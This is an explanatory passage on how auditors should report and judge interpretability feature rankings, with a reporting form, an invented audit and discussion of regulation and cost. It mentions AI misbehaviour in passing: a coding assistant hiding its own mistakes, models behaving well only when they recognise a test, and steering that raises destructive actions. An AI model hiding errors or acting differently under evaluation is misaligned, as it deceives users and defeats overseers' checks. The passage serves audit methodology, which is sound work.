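Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether clearer features are also more useful for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. The question matters because auditors may be tempted to steer only with features whose labels are easy to understand. The researchers trained 90 dictionaries for three models and rated how well descriptions fitted the features. They also measured how well steering made the model write about the described concept while staying fluent and following instructions. They chose the steering strength using five instructions and scored it on five others.

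Kendall's rank correlation between the dictionaries' interpretability and steering ratings was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, this means that the more interpretable of two dictionaries was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. When Wang and colleagues kept only features that strongly changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero. These results compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show how well one feature's rating predicts its own effect. They also concern steering the model to write about a concept, which is quite different from blackmail or sabotage.

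Large differences in activity may predict how well steering works no better than clear labels do. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between how far apart two contrasting sets of activations were and how well the resulting direction steered the model.

Labels can also suggest the wrong causes. Steering Mythos Preview toward emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less before acting. Steering toward frustration or paranoia made them less likely. Someone choosing candidates by their labels would probably have tested "paranoia" and skipped "peaceful". The directions for positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions in transcripts without steering, which suggests they matter in normal use too.

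## How to report a ranking and how to judge one

Standard errors, resampling, confirmation and steering each produce only a few numbers, so auditors can fit the evidence for a top feature on one page, next to the list.

### A reporting form

| Entry | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Features scored and features filtered out | How many competitors the top feature had, and which features the ranking can't cover |
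| Prompts and scenario families | Whether 500 prompts are really a sample of three families |
| Score, standard error and starting level | Whether the change stands out from noise, and whether it is large |
| How and when the auditors chose $k$ | Whether they ended the list where it looked best |
| Who wrote the labels, and when | Whether anyone renamed features after seeing the results |
| Overlap under resampling and with other pipelines | Whether the same features come back |
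| Matches in dictionaries with other seeds | Whether the feature is an accident of one training run |
| Confirmation estimate beside discovery estimate | How much the effect shrank |
| Rank interval | Whether "first" means more than "near the top" |
| Controls | Whether harmless texts or random features give a similar result |
| Tests that failed | How many attempts the successes came from |

Filtering can remove a large share of features. Van der Ben and colleagues lost 51% of their features for Apertus-8B when they required ten example texts per feature.

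Outsiders can't easily check the last entry, but auditors can make it more credible by fixing their plan before they start. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, put a timestamped analysis plan in a public repository before the main experiment and drafted two abstracts so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise. A company that wants to keep its plan confidential could first publish only a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file, and release the plan later.

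A ranking with an empty entry can still be useful, but it supports fewer conclusions. For example, Anthropic's lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came without standard errors, so readers can tell which kinds of features appear on them but not whether the top feature reliably ranks first.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, a company wants to know whether post-training changed how its coding assistant deals with its own mistakes. The auditors compare an early snapshot with the final model on scenarios in which the assistant has broken something and could hide it. They rank features by how much their activation differs between the two, and the top feature is labeled "hiding mistakes".

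| Entry | Invented result for "hiding mistakes" |
|---|---|
| Features | 1,000,000 scored; 600,000 dropped because they were active on fewer than ten discovery prompts; 400,000 ranked |
| Prompts | Discovery: 100 prompts from 4 families. Confirmation: 400 new prompts from 16 new families |
| Discovery score | A rise of 0.30 from a starting level of 0.50, standard error 0.04; the runner-up rose by 0.29 |
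| Choice of $k$ | Ten, fixed before scoring |
| Labels | A language model wrote them before the audit. Two people checked the top ten on new texts before the confirmation run, and found this feature also active on ordinary confidentiality |
| Resampling and pipelines | In the top ten in 91% of bootstrap lists and first in 40%; in the top ten in 10 of 12 pipeline versions |
| Other seeds | A match in 2 of 3 new dictionaries, with cosines of 0.91 and 0.88 and ranks of 3 and 21; 45% of all features match on average |
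| Confirmation score | A rise of 0.21 from 0.50, standard error 0.02; up in 14 of 16 families |
| Rank | 4th on the confirmation set, with an interval from 1 to 140 |
| Controls | A rise of 0.12 (standard error 0.02) on harmless versions of the 400 prompts; steering on 200 further prompts, with 39 random features for comparison |
| Failed tests | Steering with this feature; confirmation of three other features, including "lying to users", which fell from 0.27 to 0.04 |

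The discovery score is 7.5 standard errors above zero, well over the 5.2 required when there are 400,000 features. The auditors could be confident that something had changed, but not that the change was as large as 0.30. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the estimate to 0.25. On the new prompts, the estimate was 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.25, which is 30% smaller than on the discovery set. The lower end of this interval exceeds the threshold the auditors had set beforehand, which was half the corrected effect, or 0.125.

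For a claim about such scenarios in general, each family counts once. In a sign test, chance alone would produce increases in at least 14 of 16 families only 0.2% of the time, below the 0.5% limit for ten candidates.

The auditors named the feature before the confirmation run, so the rank interval needs only comparisons with this one feature. With equal and independent standard errors, another feature is clearly higher or lower if its score differs by at least

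$$4.7 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.02 \approx 0.133.$$

"Hiding mistakes" could still rank first, because no feature scored above 0.343. It could also rank as low as 140th, because 140 of the 400,000 features scored 0.077 or higher.

The controls matter more than the rank for interpreting this result. Over half of the rise also occurred on the harmless versions. The two rises differ by 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.15 if their errors are independent. In the steering test, seven of the 39 random features changed how often the assistant hid a mistake by at least as much as the chosen feature did, which gives a p-value of 8/40, or 0.20.

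Someone who had seen only the discovery list might have written:

> Post-training made the assistant 60% more deceptive, and hiding mistakes is now its most active concept.

The evidence allows a longer and duller statement:

> A feature that responds to hidden mistakes and to ordinary confidentiality became more active during post-training. On 400 new prompts from 16 families of coding scenarios, its average activity rose from 0.50 to 0.71 (95% interval for the rise: 0.17 to 0.25). On harmless versions of the scenarios, it rose by more than half as much. Its true rank among the 400,000 features ranked could be anywhere from 1 to 140. Suppressing it changed behaviour no more than suppressing random features often does.

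The headline takes its 60% from the discovery score and presents a feature's activity as behaviour. It also presents the largest increase as the highest level, although many other features could be far more active in both snapshots. With room for only two sentences, the auditors should drop the rank and keep the result on harmless scenarios.

### How the form compares with other proposals

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a shorter checklist for interpretability ratings. Researchers report the corpus, how they selected example texts, how many random draws they made, which model wrote the explanations, and at least one measure of stability. To get that measure, they repeat the rating while varying one factor. The default is the draw of texts, which costs the least to repeat. The ratings pass this Stability Check if the top-k lists overlap at least twice as much as chance predicts, and if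 the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance from one run to the next. The ratio equals the factor in normal shrinkage, so a rating that barely passes has top scores that are, on average, about twice as far above the mean as they should be. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the texts, the highest value among the four ratings was 0.35, so none of them passed this part of the check.

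Their checklist suits its purpose of comparing dictionaries across papers, but it isn't enough for an audit finding because it has no fields for confirmation on new data, controls or the features that dropped out.

Another option is to fix a panel of features before the audit. In Wu and Che's atlas, each feature comes with a description, its top example texts, and a record of how strongly each reference model supports it. All of this exists before the new model arrives, so nobody can adjust a label to suit the result. Before drawing a conclusion about the new model, Wu and Che also require one sign beyond a feature's activity on a prompt, such as a change in behaviour when they intervene on the feature. But features missing from the atlas need new labels and checks in every audit.

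A company could get some of the same benefit from its own dictionary by naming, say, 50 features before each audit. An increase in one of them would then need to reach only 3.1 standard errors, compared with 5.3 for a feature picked from a million. The company would still need a ranking to find problems that nobody had thought of.

Mahale proposes a rule for when a finding is stable enough to file with a regulator. Mahale varied seven choices in the search for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for a task like naming the recipient in a story. Of 15,840 combinations of these choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components take part. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in the early layers,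 and the second most common (28%) placed it in the late layers.

Under Mahale's rule, a finding is acceptable at tolerance $\alpha$ if the share $\pi^*$ of analyses that give the most common statement satisfies

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

In the invented audit, the feature stayed in the top ten in 10 of 12 pipeline versions, or 83%. The statement "this feature is in the top ten" was therefore false in 17% of versions, so it would pass with a tolerance of 20% but not 10%.

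The rule spares a regulator from deciding which pipeline is right, but the share depends on which versions count. One of Mahale's four metrics produced 52% of the surviving results, because most combinations with the other three gave no circuit. A company could also raise its share by adding versions that barely differ. Mahale requires a citation for each choice, which limits this padding but doesn't prevent it. The experiment covers only one small model and one task, so the 73% may not carry over to feature rankings in large models.

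Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want researchers to develop guidelines together on an online platform, where they could also post failed replications and partial results. One precedent they cite is MIAME, a 2001 standard for what biologists report about microarray experiments. In response to the objection that standards stifle new ideas, they say guidelines should set only minimal requirements. They also warn against treating a checklist as proof of correctness. That warning applies to the form above, because auditors could fill in every entry even if all 20 of their scenario families had the same flaw.

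The form has no entry for how many relevant texts a feature misses, a check that Lan and colleagues recommend. A feature can stay inactive on some texts that contain its concept because another feature has absorbed those cases. Auditors who report that a concept did not become more active should therefore also report this number.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes that evaluators run the researchers' code, and counts a replication as successful if the results are within 5% of the original. That limit is sensible for rerunning a ranking on the same prompts, but it would be far too strict for new prompts, on which the invented feature still passed after its effect fell by 30%.

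### What regulators and evaluators ask for

There seems to be no official standard for interpretability evidence yet. The closest requirements are in the EU's AI Act, which, as Mahale notes, requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and asks them to assess the technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs. The passages Mahale quotes don't specify how consistent an explanation must be when someone else repeats the analysis.

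The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has stricter evidence requirements. Model evaluations must show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). These criteria match the form quite well. Controls mostly address internal validity, new scenario families address external validity, and resampling and other seeds address reproducibility.

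The Network has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US. Its guidance covers automated tests of a model's answers but not how to interpret the results, so it doesn't establish what a feature ranking can show. Some of its advice also applies to feature rankings. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they begin, record every change to the procedure, and compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample.

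Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that external evaluators need access to model internals, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. With that access, evaluators could complete the reporting form themselves, but they would still need to decide how much evidence is enough.

### The dispute over cost

Companies may reply that they can't do all this in the few weeks before a release, and Lan and colleagues concede that exhaustive testing of frontier models becomes "computationally prohibitive". On this view, a ranking only has to produce leads worth following. In *AuditBench*, a feature list helped an agent find one of the hidden behaviours even though no one had confirmed the list first.

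However, most of the form takes little computation. In the invented audit, the auditors do the resampling and calculate the standard errors and rank interval from scores they already have. The confirmation prompts and their harmless versions total 800, so testing them on two snapshots takes 1,600 runs. Steering takes 8,200 new answers: 200 without steering, 200 with the chosen feature and 200 with each of the 39 random features. Only the three extra dictionaries need training, and a company can train them on an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

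Varying the whole pipeline can take much more compute. Mahale says measuring stability takes little compute compared with the search that produces the circuits, but that search covered 1,320 settings. A search of that size is manageable for GPT-2 small but might not be for a frontier model.

Unreliable leads can also make an audit worse. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their auditing agents summaries from Petri, a tool that runs automated test conversations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the other agents almost never raised. On one group of models, access to Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points. A feature list full of false leads could distract auditors in the same way.

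A stricter standard is most justified when people outside the team rely on the result. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgment, and notes that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that others could verify or falsify. A top-ten list without scores has this problem, because an outsider who gets a different list can't tell whether the two results conflict.

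### Exploration, warning and reassurance

Both sides are right about different uses of a ranking. Suppose that acting on a finding costs $C$, and that ignoring it costs $L$ if it is real. Acting is worthwhile if the probability $p$ that the finding is real satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If testing a lead takes one day and a real lead saves 20 days of searching, one real lead in 20 is enough to justify the testing. If a missed problem would do as much harm as a 50-week delay, a 2% chance of a real problem is enough to justify delaying the release by one week.

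| Use | What the auditors should have |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Number of features scored and filtered out, scores with standard errors, the choice of $k$ |
| Warning | All of this, plus a confirmation estimate from new scenario families, harmless controls and the failed tests |
| Reassurance | All of this, plus dictionaries with other seeds, upper limits for features named in advance, planted behaviours and a check by an outside team |

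Auditors shouldn't delay a serious warning until every entry is complete. They can report the finding to decision-makers at once, label it unconfirmed, and start the confirmation run the same day. They should still finish that run, because people will stop taking warnings seriously if most turn out to be false.

When an audit is used to reassure, the inequality is reversed, and the company should release the model only if the chance of a serious problem is below 2%. Companies do use audits this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, as one step in its case, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. If such an assessment includes a feature list with nothing worrying on it, readers need to know how often the list would have shown a real problem.

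Suppose the auditors initially put the chance of a dangerous increase in deception at 20%, the limit for release is 2%, and the audit never raises a false alarm. For a clean result to lower the chance to 2%, the audit must detect about 92% of real increases. To show this detection rate with 95% confidence, the auditors would have to find 36 planted behaviours in a row. The best tool in *AuditBench* led the agent to the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs. At that rate, a clean result would lower the chance from 20% to about 10%, which is about five times the limit.
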